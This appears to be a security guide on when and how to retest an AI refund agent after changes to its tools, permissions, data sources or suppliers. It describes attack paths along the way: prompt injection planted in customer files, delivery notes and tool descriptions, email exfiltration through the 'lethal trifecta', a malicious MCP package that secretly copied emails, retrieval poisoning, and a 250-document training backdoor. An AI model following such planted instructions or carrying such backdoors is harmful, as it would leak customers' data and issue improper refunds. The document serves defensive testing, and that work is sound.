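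Even a well-meant edit to a tool can change what an agent does. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered the tools on 123 servers in ways that real developers do, and gave agents the same tasks before and after the changes. Scores fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one case, a new description of a tool for fetching web pages mentioned a "configurable request body". The agent running Sonnet then added invalid options to a web address, failed to get a list of recent papers, and published a page of papers from 2023 instead.

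Tool annotations, such as a label marking a tool as read-only, are hints and not guarantees (MCP Blog, 2026). The protocol requires clients to distrust them unless they come from a trusted server, but a company may approve a server once and never reconsider whether to trust it. If the company's client asks a person to confirm every call except those to read-only tools, the server's operator could remove that check for a tool by relabelling it as read-only.

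### How often tools change

Four studies from 2026 measured different parts of this problem. Liu and colleagues compared the tool definitions in the first and latest versions of 515 servers. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined the official MCP registry, where developers list servers for others to find. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) followed the same registry for 89 days. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sent the same requests to real tools while keeping the tools' version numbers fixed.

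| Study | What it compared | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Original tools with those in the latest version | 32.5% modified, 22.1% dropped |
| Kraishan | Registry entries of 8,900 servers with more than one version | 40.6% changed silently, 4.2% moved to another host |
| Bharti | Registry entries after 30 days | 11.9% changed in any way, 3.3% in their description |
| Chen and colleagues | Responses of 59 tools over eleven weeks | Seven tools responded differently |

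Only the first row is about tool definitions. The registry does not store these definitions, so Kraishan and Bharti could compare only the details listed in each entry, such as a short summary of the server and its address. About nine in ten of Kraishan's silent changes involved a rewritten summary, which may have no effect on an agent. Liu and colleagues' percentages cover each server's whole history, so they are not monthly rates.

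The 370 servers that moved to another host are more worrying. Kraishan believes most of these moves were routine, but notes that neither the registry nor a client can tell a migration from a takeover. Such moves seem to be rare in any one month. *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (2026) rechecked 991 registry entries in November, and only six listed a different address than in October.

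Few of these changes are likely to be attacks. Kraishan scanned the code of 14,353 servers and found no tool descriptions with hidden instructions of the kind that researchers have demonstrated, though the scanner would miss disguised instructions. The refund company should therefore expect most changed definitions to be ordinary maintenance, but it still needs to look at them because its tests used the old definitions.

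### What the change notice guarantees

An MCP server can notify clients when its tools change, but a company can't rely on receiving the notice. Servers that support the notice "should" send it but aren't required to. Under Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026), the client must also request notices by opening a connection that stays open. The server replies with the kinds of notice it agrees to send, which may not include tool changes.

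The notice indicates only that the list has changed, so the client must fetch the list again and compare it with the previous version. The notice also doesn't cover new code behind an unchanged definition, and a dishonest operator would not send it.

Some clients may ignore the notice. In *MCP*, a request on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a user reported that Cursor's command-line agent did not fetch the new tool list until the user restarted the session. Until a client fetches the new list, the model sees the old tool descriptions, but its calls run the server's current code.

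The protocol's July 2026 revision introduced a change that is more useful to testers. Every tool list now comes with a limit on how long it can be reused, which is five minutes in the specification's example (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The refund company can fetch the list again whenever the limit expires, even if no notice arrives. It should use the live agent's credentials, because a server may show different tools to callers with different permissions.

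### What a hash catches and misses

The company can hash each approved tool definition and compare the hashes whenever its software fetches the tool list. If a hash differs, the software should block the tool until somebody has read the old and new definitions side by side. The hash should cover the parameters and annotations as well as the description. The company also needs to record which tools were on the list, because adding a tool does not change the hashes of the others.

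Small technical differences can cause false alarms. The protocol recommends that servers return tools in a consistent order but does not require it, so a company that hashes the whole list should sort it first. Bharti once wrongly classed 34 of 781 records as out of date by comparing hashes of raw text with hashes of text that another program had stripped of extra spaces.

A company with hundreds of tool servers would probably miss most description changes if it rechecked only the servers that change often. In Bharti's test on the registry, rechecking the 5% of servers with the most past changes would have caught only about 20% of later description changes among servers already seen, because most of the servers that changed had no history of changing. Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its hash changes and checking the full list periodically.

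Hashing works well for changed text and poorly for changed behaviour:

| Change at the courier | Does a definition's hash change? | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A new instruction in the description | Yes | The hash |
| A new parameter | Yes | The hash |
| An extra tool | No | The recorded list of tools |
| A move to another host | No | A pin on the host's name |
| New code behind the same definition | No | Repeated test requests, in some cases |
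| A hidden copy of the data sent elsewhere | No | Monitoring of outgoing traffic, if the company can see it |

Security researchers use the term "rug pull" for a server that becomes malicious after gaining trust. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, lists backdoored code behind an unchanged interface as one form.

Chen and colleagues' method detects some of these attacks. On the day of approval, the company sends the tool a set of test requests and stores the responses. Later it secretly picks some of those requests, sends them again and compares the new responses with the stored ones. In an experiment where altered tools corrupted 15 of 16 tasks, the check reduced that number to nine. Two altered tools always passed because none of the stored requests used the part that had changed. The method also can't detect a tool that gives the right answer while secretly sending data to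 someone else.

A fixed version number doesn't guarantee that a tool will stay the same. Three of the seven real tools in the table above changed after the researchers reinstalled the same version, possibly because the installation brought in newer libraries.

### The postmark-mcp package

The first malicious MCP server reported in real use worked this way. Postmark is a company that delivers email for other businesses. In September 2025, somebody copied the code of its MCP server and published it as "postmark-mcp" on npm, a public repository of JavaScript packages. Postmark had not published its server there and was not involved in the copy.

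According to Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, the first 15 versions worked as expected. The only change in version 1.0.16 was an added line that put the attacker's address in the BCC field of every email, so the attacker received a hidden copy.

If that is right, every tool definition kept the same hash. Repeating test requests probably would not have revealed the change either, because the tool still sent the email and reported success. The model could not have detected the change because the extra address never appeared in its context.

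Pinning the package itself would have worked better. A company that stayed on version 1.0.15 never ran the malicious line, and anyone who compared the two versions before upgrading had only one changed line to read. Testers could also have caught the change by connecting the tool to a dummy mail server that records every recipient but delivers nothing. The refund company should run that test on each new version of any email tool.

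Waiting a day before upgrading would have avoided both malicious LiteLLM releases, but not the malicious version of the AI agent server that Koi reported. The Hacker News (2025) dates that version to 17 September, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates Koi's report to 25 September, eight days later. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), the machine-readable record that scanners use, came out the day after the report.

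The Hacker News reports that the developer first uploaded the package on 15 September, two days before the malicious version, so the dates do not support Koi's presentation of the case as a warning about tools that behave well for months. The technique would work just as well after a longer wait, however, and a longer record of good behaviour would make people less likely to check. Koi's estimate of about 300 affected organisations is a guess, based on the assumption that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use.

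### When the refund agent gains email

A new permission can change what an attacker gains from text the agent has always read. Suppose a manager lets the refund agent send email to confirm refunds, but leaves the model, its instructions and the refund tool unchanged.

The agent reads untrusted text from three sources: customers' messages, uploaded files and the courier's tracking results, which include delivery notes that strangers can write. Before the change, it could take two actions that mattered, replying in the chat and issuing a refund, so there were six paths from an untrusted source to an action. Sending email adds three more, one for each source. In general, a new action adds one path for each untrusted source, and a new untrusted source adds one for each action.

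The new paths are also more dangerous than the old ones:

| Where the agent reads the planted text | Worst result before | New result with email |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's own conversation | An improper refund of up to $200 | Staff get an email from the company's own system asking them to approve a larger refund |
| Another customer's conversation | That customer gets a false reply or an improper refund | The attacker gets that customer's details |
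| A delivery note from the courier | An improper refund of up to $200 | Either of the above, from someone who is not even a customer |

The middle row applies if a search of the document store can return one customer's file in another customer's conversation. Before the agent could send email, a criminal who planted instructions in such a file could affect only what the other customer saw. With email, the agent can also send information to the criminal.

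The change in the first row affects a control that nobody modified. The payment service still rejects any unapproved refund above $200, so the refund-limit test result is still correct. But the limit protects the company only if staff decide well which refunds to approve, and an email from the company's own agent may look like a good reason to approve one. In an earlier exercise, the red team phoned those staff but did not test how they would respond to an email from the agent.

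The middle row also shows how two harmless permissions can become dangerous together. An agent that reads customers' files can't send them to an outsider if it can only communicate within the conversation, and an agent that can email anyone has nothing secret to send if it reads only the public returns policy. If one agent can both read the files and email anyone, and it also reads text from strangers, a stranger can tell it to send the files. Simon Willison calls this combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta".

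Approving permissions one at a time will miss the risk from combining them, because each request looks reasonable by itself. In a blog post, Model Context Protocol (2026) similarly argues that the risk from tools depends on the whole session, not on any single server. ETSI requires organisations to risk-assess an AI system's permissions on other systems and to grant only those it needs. The refund company should assess the full list of what the agent can read and do each time that list grows.

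The company could avoid most of the new risk by having its mail server accept only fixed templates, sent only to the address on the current customer's account. Testers can check this as they checked the refund limit, by bypassing the model and sending forbidden requests directly to the mail server. They should then test the full agent with text planted in each of the three sources. The six older paths need only a sample of tests, mainly to check that adding the email tool has not changed how the model treats invoices.

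Taking a permission away usually makes an agent safer, but it can make some attacks easier. For example, an agent that loses access to order records can no longer compare an invoice with what the customer bought, so a false invoice may work more often.

### New documents and new authors

When a logged-in customer uploads another invoice to the refund agent's document store, a log entry is enough. The invoice is a familiar kind of content, and the false-invoice test already assumed that such a customer might be lying. Testers would never finish if every upload led to a retest.

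An agent needs a new test when someone new can add to the data it reads and earlier tests didn't consider what that person could do. For example, if the sales department lets outside traders upload product sheets, the agent may read one trader's file in hundreds of customers' conversations, whereas a customer's invoice should appear only in that customer's own conversations. The company should test whether the agent follows instructions planted in product sheets before it allows these uploads. If traders could upload only invoices, under the same restrictions as customers, the earlier test result would probably still cover them.

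Write access to the policy folder matters most because the agent has to treat the returns policy as true, whereas it has to treat an uploaded invoice only as a claim. Someone who can edit the policy could add that customers without receipts get a full refund, without needing to trick the model. If the company gives an outside marketing agency access to that folder, it should repeat the false-invoice test with false policies as well.

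Edits to a data source by its usual authors need a review. If the finance department starts allowing refunds without a receipt for items under $50, some refunds that testers counted as successful attacks would now be correct. The reviewer has to decide whether the old attack success rate is still valid.

A large document collection offers little protection against planted texts. PoisonedRAG, an attack presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, targeted systems that search a collection of documents before answering. Planting five texts per question in a collection of millions produced the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time. The attack works because the search looks for the most relevant text, and an attacker can write a text to match the question. Someone with permission to upload five files could therefore pose as much risk as someone who uploads thousands.

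### A website with a new owner

The agent might also read pages the company does not control, such as a kettle maker's warranty terms. If the maker closes and its domain expires, anyone can buy the domain and publish new terms at the same address. The agent's settings would not change, and the new page might look identical to the old one for months.

In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues studied large image datasets distributed as lists of web addresses, from which each user had to download the images. Anyone who bought an expired domain on a list could choose what later users downloaded from it. The researchers calculated that $60 worth of domains would have been enough to control 0.01% of either of two well-known datasets. Those datasets are old now, but an agent that reads live web pages depends on domain owners in the same way.

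The company can record the expiry date and registered owner of each outside domain that its agent reads, and watch for changes. This will not catch every sale, because many owners hide their names and a company that owns a domain can be sold without the registration changing. Comparing hashes of the page over time will detect new wording, but will also flag updates by the genuine owner. Warranty terms rarely change, so saving an approved copy and letting the agent read only that is safer.

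When a domain changes owner, the company should disconnect it before testing anything. Even if a test shows that the page is harmless, the new owner could replace it the next day. If the company wants to keep using the site, it should treat the new owner as a new author and test what happens when the page contains false terms or planted instructions.

### A poisoned training source

Data poisoning means planting malicious examples in the data that a developer uses to train a model. A poisoned training example can affect the model long after someone deletes the file, because the model has already learned from it. A poisoned document in the refund agent's store, by contrast, stops having an effect once someone deletes it, unless the agent has saved something from it.

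In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents were enough to give a language model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen phrase sets off. They tested models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number of documents required stayed about the same, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

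The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and the researchers did not know whether the result would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The result is still a good reason not to judge a poisoned source by its share of the data. Suppose the refund company had trained its own small invoice-sorting model on two million examples, then learned that someone had tampered with a source that supplied 300 of them. The source would account for only 0.015% of the data, but it would have supplied more examples than the 250 poisoned ones in the study.

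The company would first need to know whether it had used the tampered files. Because people usually discover poisoning only after training, ETSI requires developers to document how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how the model uses it. It also recommends recording the source, such as the page's address, and the date and time they obtained the data. If the website changed hands in May and the company downloaded its copy in March, the new owner could not have altered that copy. If the company recorded only the address, it has to assume that its copy was tampered with.

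Retesting is weak protection against a backdoor. The model behaves normally until the trigger appears in its input, so it could withstand every stored attack and still contain the backdoor. If the report of the poisoning names the trigger, testers should try it, but a pass would not rule out other triggers. The company should remove the tampered source, retrain from a version of the model that was not trained on it, and run its full set of tests on the new model.

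The company has fewer options for the hosted model behind its agent because it cannot inspect or retrain that model. It can ask the provider whether the training data included the source, test the model with any trigger that researchers have published, and rely more on controls outside the model, such as the $200 limit.

### Retest or log entry

The need to repeat a test after one of these changes depends on whether the earlier test already allowed for an attacker in the position the change makes possible. If it did, logging the change is usually enough.

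| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| Another invoice from a logged-in customer | Log entry |
| A spelling correction in a tool's description | Log entry, once somebody has read it |
| A policy edit by the usual authors | Review of which refunds the test counted as improper |
| A new instruction or parameter in a tool's definition | Retest of the attacks that involve that tool |
| A new version of an email tool | Retest with a dummy mail server |
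| A tool server on a new host | Confirmation from the operator through a known contact, and a retest if the operator or code has changed |
| A new action, such as sending email | Retest of that action with every untrusted source |
| A new group of authors, or a new file type | Retest of that source with every action |
| A website with a new owner | Disconnection, and a retest before any reconnection |
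| A poisoned source in the company's own training data | Retraining, then a full retest |

The file type belongs in the table because a new type can give the same author a new way to plant text. If the company starts to accept spreadsheets, the same customers can hide instructions in cells and comments, which scanned invoices don't have.

A log entry should contain enough detail to let someone reopen the decision. If a customer's account turns out to belong to a criminal, the company will want to find every file that came from it and every conversation in which the agent read one. To do that, it needs a record of each document's author, date and source, and of which documents the agent used. ETSI also recommends an audit log of changes to a model's instructions and configuration. With both logs, the company can tell whether the agent read the criminal's files before or after it gained the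 right to send email.

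## Writing a trigger rule with thresholds, deadlines and an owner

After a company decides which changes call for a retest, it still has to make sure that someone runs it. A written trigger rule sets out in advance who watches for a change, how serious the change must be and how soon someone must act. An instruction such as "retest when threats change" leaves these questions open, so everyone can reasonably assume that a colleague is handling the retest.

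### The parts of a rule

A trigger rule starts with a signal, such as a security advisory or a hash that no longer matches its pinned value. The matching condition determines whether the signal concerns this system, and the threshold is how serious a matching event must be before the company runs a test. The rule also needs a scope (which attacks to run), a deadline, an interim measure to limit harm until the result is in, and one named person as owner, with a deputy. If the owner decides not to test, the company records that decision.

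A trigger rule should keep the matching condition separate from the threshold. A rule that covers "critical vulnerabilities in our software" mixes the two, and people tend to argue about severity scores as a result. A flaw in a library the agent never loads does not meet the matching condition, however high its score.

Here are three complete rules for the refund agent. The deadlines are invented.

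| Part | Flaw in the gateway | Malicious gateway release | Changed courier tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Maintainers' advisory, private security release, scanner alert or entry on CISA's list | Notice from the maintainers, the package repository or a security researcher | A tool definition, tool list or host name that differs from its pin |
| Matching condition | The company runs an affected version, and nobody has shown that attackers cannot reach the flaw | Any server, build machine or laptop installed the release | The agent can call the tool |
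| Threshold | An attacker could read keys, alter requests or run commands | Any match | Anything beyond a correction of spelling or layout |
| Scope | The published attack on a patched copy, 20 stored false invoices, then the full break-in test | After the clean-up, the full break-in test and many small refunds sent with the machine's credentials | Every stored attack that involves the tool, and text planted in any new field |
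| Deadline | Decision in 4 hours, short tests in 3 days, break-in test in 14 days | Installation records searched in 4 hours, tests before automatic refunds resume | Definition read in 1 working day, tests before the tool returns |
| Interim measure | Close the gateway to outsiders and patch it | Isolate the machines, replace their credentials and switch off automatic refunds | The agent's software blocks the tool, and staff look up parcels |
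| Owner | Gateway engineer on duty | Head of security | Engineer in charge of the agent's tools |
| Record if no test | Proof that the flaw does not match, and what would reopen the decision | Machines searched, and how | Both definitions and the reader's name |

Under the first rule, the company treats a flaw as reachable until somebody shows that it isn't, so an engineer cannot dismiss it without investigating. FedRAMP, the US programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, uses a similar default. Its notice about new vulnerability rules tells cloud providers to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless there is evidence that they cannot (FedRAMP, 2026).

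The second rule has no severity threshold because nobody knows on the first day what the malicious code does. It covers only releases that the company might have installed, so supplier breaches that change no software need a separate rule.

The third rule can allow a full working day for reading the new definition because the software blocks the tool at once. A delay then wastes staff time but doesn't expose the agent.

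The record of a decision not to test can be short. Suppose an advisory describes a flaw in the gateway's administration page, which the company has turned off. The engineer might write: "Not tested. Page disabled since March, and a connection from outside failed at 10:40 today. Reopen if anyone enables the page." With the engineer's name and the date, this note lets a colleague check the reasoning a year later.

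### Published rules

Two sets of FedRAMP rules contain many of these parts. *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) covers weaknesses in a certified cloud service and becomes mandatory on 7 December 2026, with a grace period until 7 March 2027. *Significant Change Notification* (2026) covers changes that the cloud provider makes itself. AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 certificate, sent the Financial Stability Board a *Response to Consultation* that proposes which changes should lead a bank to reassess an AI system.

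| Part | FedRAMP on vulnerabilities | FedRAMP on changes | AIUC's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Scans, threat intelligence, bug bounties, supply chain monitoring and others | A change the provider plans or makes | A change to the model, tools, permissions, suppliers or threats, among others |
| Matching condition | Whether attackers could exploit the flaw and reach it from the internet | Whether the change is significant | Which risks, controls and tests the change affects |
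| Threshold | Possible harm to agencies | Routine, adaptive or transformative | None beyond the list |
| Scope | Automated checks on samples of changed components | Checks on the affected controls | Only the affected parts, if the bank can show that the rest is unaffected |
| Deadline | 12 hours to 192 days to reduce the risk | For notices only | None |
| Interim measure | Partial mitigation | Emergency changes first, assessment afterwards | Pausing or restricting the system, with tests that this works |
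| Owner | The cloud provider | A named approver | An accountable owner |

FedRAMP's deadlines are the most useful part to copy. In its strictest certification class, a provider should reduce the most harmful kind of risk within 12 hours if attackers are likely to exploit the flaw and can reach it from the internet. The provider has one day if attackers are likely to exploit the flaw but cannot reach it from the internet, and eight days if they are unlikely to exploit it. But these periods start when the provider evaluates the flaw, so a slow evaluation pushes back the deadline. The refund company should count its deadlines from when the signal arrives.

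FedRAMP also requires providers to keep auditable records of how they classified each potentially significant change. These records would include changes the provider judged routine, so an auditor can look for bad decisions to do nothing.

Of the three lists, only AIUC's names the threat environment as a separate kind of change, which would cover a new false invoice used against an unchanged agent. It gives no threshold, so a bank would have to decide how much a threat must change to trigger a retest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, recommends that every certificate include criteria for which changes require re-evaluation, but it says there is no consensus yet on what those criteria should be.

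None of these documents prescribes an attack to run after an event. A company can take its deadlines from FedRAMP and its list of signals from AIUC, but it has to define the scope of each retest on its own.

### How long an event waits for a test

Trigger rules can shorten the time between a harmful change and the next security test. If tests run only on a schedule and the change is equally likely to happen on any day, the average delay is half the interval between tests, which is about 182 days with annual tests and 46 days with quarterly ones.

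Now suppose the company tests once a year and also uses trigger rules. The rules catch a share *d* of the events, and the company finishes a retest three days after each of those. The remaining events wait for the annual test. The mean wait, in days, is:

3*d* + 182.5(1 − *d*)

If the rules catch 80% of events, the mean wait is 2.4 + 36.5, or about 39 days, compared with 46 days for quarterly tests alone. The two methods have the same mean wait when *d* is about 0.76, so a company whose rules catch fewer than 76% of events would have a shorter mean wait if it tested every quarter without triggers.

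| Schedule | Mean wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| Annual tests | 182 days | 365 days |
| Quarterly tests | 46 days | 91 days |
| Annual tests, with triggers that catch 80% | 39 days | 365 days |
| Quarterly tests, with triggers that catch 80% | 12 days | 91 days |

The mean makes annual tests with triggers look better than they are, because one event in five still waits for the annual test. Three-quarters of those events, or 15% of the total, wait more than 91 days, the longest wait a quarterly schedule would allow.

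The model also assumes that every test finds the problem, that all events are equally harmful, and that the three days start when the event happens. The last assumption is often wrong. FedRAMP lets a cloud provider notify customers up to ten business days after finishing an "adaptive" change, such as adding a model to an approved AI service, and requires no formal notice of routine changes, such as ordinary patches. If retests finished 14 days after each event, the rules would need to catch 81% of events to beat quarterly testing. Unannounced changes count as missed events unless the company's own checks detect them.

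The events that the rules miss, such as the raised refund limit, may also do more harm than a well-publicised flaw.

A company can estimate *d* from its scheduled tests. After each one, it lists the harmful changes since the previous test and counts how many had already set off a rule. The estimate will be rough. If the rules caught eight changes out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for *d* runs from 44% to 97%, which is too wide to show whether triggers work better than quarterly tests. The estimate is also too high if the scheduled test missed some of the same changes as the rules.

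Scheduled tests therefore remain necessary, because they limit the longest wait between tests and show how well the triggers work. Srivastava combines scheduled tests with triggers. In R-BED's illustrative defaults, teams retest safeguards monthly for systems with the highest monitoring priority and annually for those with the lowest, and they also reassess evidence after an event. FedRAMP also keeps a schedule alongside its event-based deadlines. In its strictest class, providers should do weekly checks of components that are likely to drift and monthly checks of all others. For the refund agent, a short set of attacks every quarter and a full test every year would be a sensible start.

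### Triggers that fire too often

Security teams have long dealt with alerts that are mostly false. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites one security operations centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% were real attacks. A company with three trigger rules will never see that many alerts, but its alerts can be mostly false for the same reason.

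Real attacks are rare, so even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, calls this a main driver of alert fatigue. Suppose 1,000 notices arrive in a month and five of them matter. A filter that passes all five and 5% of the rest gives the owner 55 alerts, about 50 of them false. After a few months, the owner may stop reading the alerts carefully.

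People usually respond to a noisy rule by adding an exception, and these exceptions accumulate. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran examined nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules for detecting attacks. Its maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exceptions were still in force three years later. Exceptions lasted just as long when the rule was the only one in the collection that covered a particular kind of attack.

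Many exceptions also depended on something an attacker could choose. Of those based on a file's path or name, 64.1% would have excused any program that used the right filename. The refund company could make the same mistake by excusing changes to tools labelled read-only, because each tool's operator writes that label. Each exception should have an expiry date and depend on something only the company controls.

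Ranking alerts can work better than using a fixed severity threshold. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) ranked alerts by combining five characteristics, including an alert's severity, its rarity and how many other kinds of alert the same machine had produced. On average across eight datasets, their method placed a real alert above a false one 92% of the time, compared with 72% for severity alone and 50% for chance.

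Those alerts concerned possible attacks in progress, so the figures do not apply to notices about suppliers and tools. The approach still suits a small team that can review only so many notices a week, but a notice near the bottom of the list may never get a decision. The refund company should therefore set fixed conditions that always trigger a test, and rank only the notices that don't meet them.

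Automated notices can be useful even if developers act on only some of them. According to *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026), Mirhosseini and Parnin found in 2017 that projects with automated update requests updated their dependencies 1.6 times as often as projects without notification tools, even though developers accepted only about a third of the requests.

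Too many triggers also lead to hurried tests. A tester given three days for a full penetration test will probably rerun the stored attacks and skip the new ones, leaving the company with a recent but weak result. The gateway rule therefore requires only a short test within three days and allows 14 days for the full one.

### Triggers that fire too rarely

A missed event is harder to notice than a false alarm because it produces no alert. If a rule hasn't triggered all year, there may have been no relevant events, or the advisory feed may have moved to a new address, so that the rule no longer receives advisories.

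The company can test the rule by staging events. An engineer might change a tool description on a test server, or raise the refund limit in a test copy of the payment service, without telling the owner. If no alert arrives within a day, the rule is broken. FedRAMP requires cloud providers to treat failures in their own detection process as vulnerabilities, with the same duty to fix them.

The alert must also lead to a decision. The survey of alert fatigue defines an "uninvestigated rate", the share of alerts that get no decision, which the refund company could measure every month. Under R-BED's defaults, a team with more signals than its reviewers can handle must refer the problem to a higher authority, because Srivastava does not count an unreviewed signal as monitoring. Managers can then add staff or narrow what the agent may do. Without such a rule, the reviewers would probably raise the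 threshold themselves until they could keep up.

The company's own losses should count as signals too. Allahbakhsh and colleagues want incident-response teams to treat a harmful act by an AI system as a security event whenever an attacker induced it. If the accounts team finds an improper refund and writes it off as a clerical error, the testers won't hear about the attack.

### Interim measures

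Attackers can move faster than testers. They tried to exploit the LiteLLM flaw within days of its publication. A three-day test is too slow in such a case, so the company has to limit the possible harm before it knows whether the agent is vulnerable.

Removing a permission is usually the best measure. If the payment service stops accepting requests from the agent, no false invoice can produce an automatic refund, whatever method the attacker uses. Staff then issue refunds themselves, which is slow but safe for a few days. Serving fewer customers is a weaker measure. In R-BED's refund example, the agent handles only 5% of support tickets during a pilot, but Srivastava notes that this only limits the scale of a failure. A control outside the model still has to block the harm.

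Returning to an earlier version works when the new version caused the problem, for example after a bad gateway update. It doesn't help against a new attack on an old weakness, and the earlier version may have publicly known flaws of its own. The company also needs a clean copy of the earlier version or, for a hosted model, a provider that still offers it.

Human approval can fail badly when people have to approve many requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably harmless, but Anthropic also tested people with dangerous ones. According to Hyrax, people caught 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier caught 89% of the same commands.

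Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing manual approval with the classifier as the default, so it had an interest in the result. Developers approving commands may also behave differently from staff approving payments. The results are still a good reason to limit the number of approvals. The refund company could have a program reject every claim that does not match the order record and ask staff to review only the rest. It should also add a few known false claims to the queue, since an approver who passes those provides little protection.

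An interim measure can do damage. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had a 25-minute outage after it changed its configuration to protect customers from a newly published flaw in other companies' software. Cyber Daily reports that engineers began changing the firewall, then turned off an internal testing tool across the whole network without a gradual rollout, and that this second change triggered the outage.

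The refund company should therefore rehearse its measures on a quiet day. It might find that switching off the refund tool causes the agent to promise customers refunds that never arrive. Each measure also needs an end date or a condition for lifting it. Otherwise, staff under pressure may restore the refund tool before anyone has run the test, or it may stay off for months because nobody is responsible for turning it back on.

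### When three organisations are involved

The refund company built and runs its own agent, so it can carry out all three rules except for the supplier's part. Now suppose a retailer buys the same agent from a software firm that uses a model provider. When a new false invoice appears, each of the three companies could assume that the other two are handling it.

The retailer should make the final decision, because it loses the money and knows how the agent is set up. In its example of an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund, AIUC also leaves the institution using the agent, rather than the assessor or tool provider, to decide whether the risk is acceptable. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notifications* similarly requires agencies that use a cloud service to account for the risk of significant changes, most of which the provider may make without advance approval.

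The other tasks should go to whoever can do them fastest:

| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Announce a model change or a breach at the model provider | Model provider, to the software firm and the retailer |
| Reproduce the new attack on the standard agent | Software firm, once for all its customers |
| Test the attack with the retailer's policies, documents and refund limit | Retailer, or the software firm on the retailer's behalf |
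| Switch off automatic refunds | Retailer, without asking anyone |
| Correct the agent's instructions or tools | Software firm |
| Decide when automatic refunds resume | Retailer |

The software firm's test saves work because a hundred retailers do not each need to rebuild the same attack. But a pass on the standard agent is weak evidence for a retailer that lets outside traders upload files. If the firm's test and the retailer's own test disagree, the retailer should rely on its own.

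The retailer's ability to switch off refunds matters most in the first hours of an attack. If only the software firm can switch them off, an attack that starts on a Friday evening may continue until somebody answers a support ticket on Monday. The retailer should have the switch on its own payment service and test it before signing the contract.

Laws and government directives may not assign the remaining tasks. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) explains that CISA's June directive on patching binds federal agencies but not their contractors, so CISA told agencies to review their contracts. A retailer has to review its contract with its software firm too. The contract should set a deadline for reproducing a reported attack, state who pays for the retest, and give the name and phone number of a person at each company who can act outside office hours. The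 retailer should call those numbers once or twice a year, because people change jobs and may leave the rule without an owner.

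## Running the repeat test and comparing the results

When a trigger rule calls for a retest, somebody has to decide how much of the old test to repeat, run it so that the two results are comparable, and act on any difference. A small retest may miss a loss of security, and one that differs from the original in several ways may give a different result even if the system's security hasn't changed.

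### Choosing the size of the test

The smallest useful retest checks one control. If the payment service gets a patch, a tester can bypass the model and send the service 20 refund requests above its $200 limit. The service's code either enforces the limit or doesn't, so a few requests are enough, and the control has failed if the service accepts even one.

A targeted test covers every path the event could affect, such as all attacks involving the courier's tracking tool. In a full exercise, people attack the whole system without a script. The company needs a full exercise when nobody can tell how far an event's effects reach, for example after a malicious gateway release has run for a day.

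Software engineers can make this choice using change-impact analysis, which identifies the parts of a program a change could affect, and regression test selection, which picks the tests that cover those parts. Often, they record which functions each test runs. When an engineer edits a function, the testing software selects the tests that ran it. The refund company can use this approach for its payment service and its gateway.

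Dependency analysis can't narrow down the tests when the model changes, because every request passes through the same weights and the analysis would select every test that uses the model. Nor can anyone look inside an updated model for the part that handles invoices. Some automatic software repair tools ask a language model to choose the relevant tests. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, calls this unsound because the choice rests on a model's judgement rather than an analysis of dependencies. The language model may pick irrelevant tests or leave out the one that would have exposed the fault.

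Another option is to select tests by how the agent behaves. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) tries this on agents that fix software bugs. The method groups stored tests on which the agent behaved similarly and mostly passed or mostly failed. After a change, it runs a few tests from each group, compares the agent's logs with the old ones, and ranks the groups by how likely the agent is to have got worse at them. With four tests per group, the method scored 0.58 to 0.61 on a measure of how early the groups that got worse appear in the ranking, compared with 0.40 to 0.45 for random order. But the groups averaged eight to ten tests, so this meant running nearly half of all the tests.

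The results also suggest that a change that looks small can do more harm than one that looks big. One edit to a prompt made 28 of 52 groups worse, while an upgrade from Claude 4.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Opus made 7 of 52 worse. The comparison is rough because the two experiments started from different agents, and neither involved attacks.

Automated attacks may cost the refund company only cents each, so carefully selecting which ones to rerun saves little. The company can rerun all its stored invoices after any change to the model, the instructions or the gateway, and use selection to decide where human testers spend their time. If an attack succeeds in a quick sample but didn't in the old test, the tester should run the next larger test.

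### Old attacks and fresh ones

A sound retest has two parts. The regression suite shows whether old weaknesses have returned, and fresh attacks look for new ones.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen test suite covering the system's main tasks and its past failures. The suite runs automatically when the model, the prompts or the method of ranking retrieved documents changes, or after a major update to the documents. The checks accept differences in wording but flag broken rules, such as a leak or a weaker refusal. Badagi and colleagues would look first at failures the team once fixed by rewording a prompt, because a new model may respond to that wording differently.

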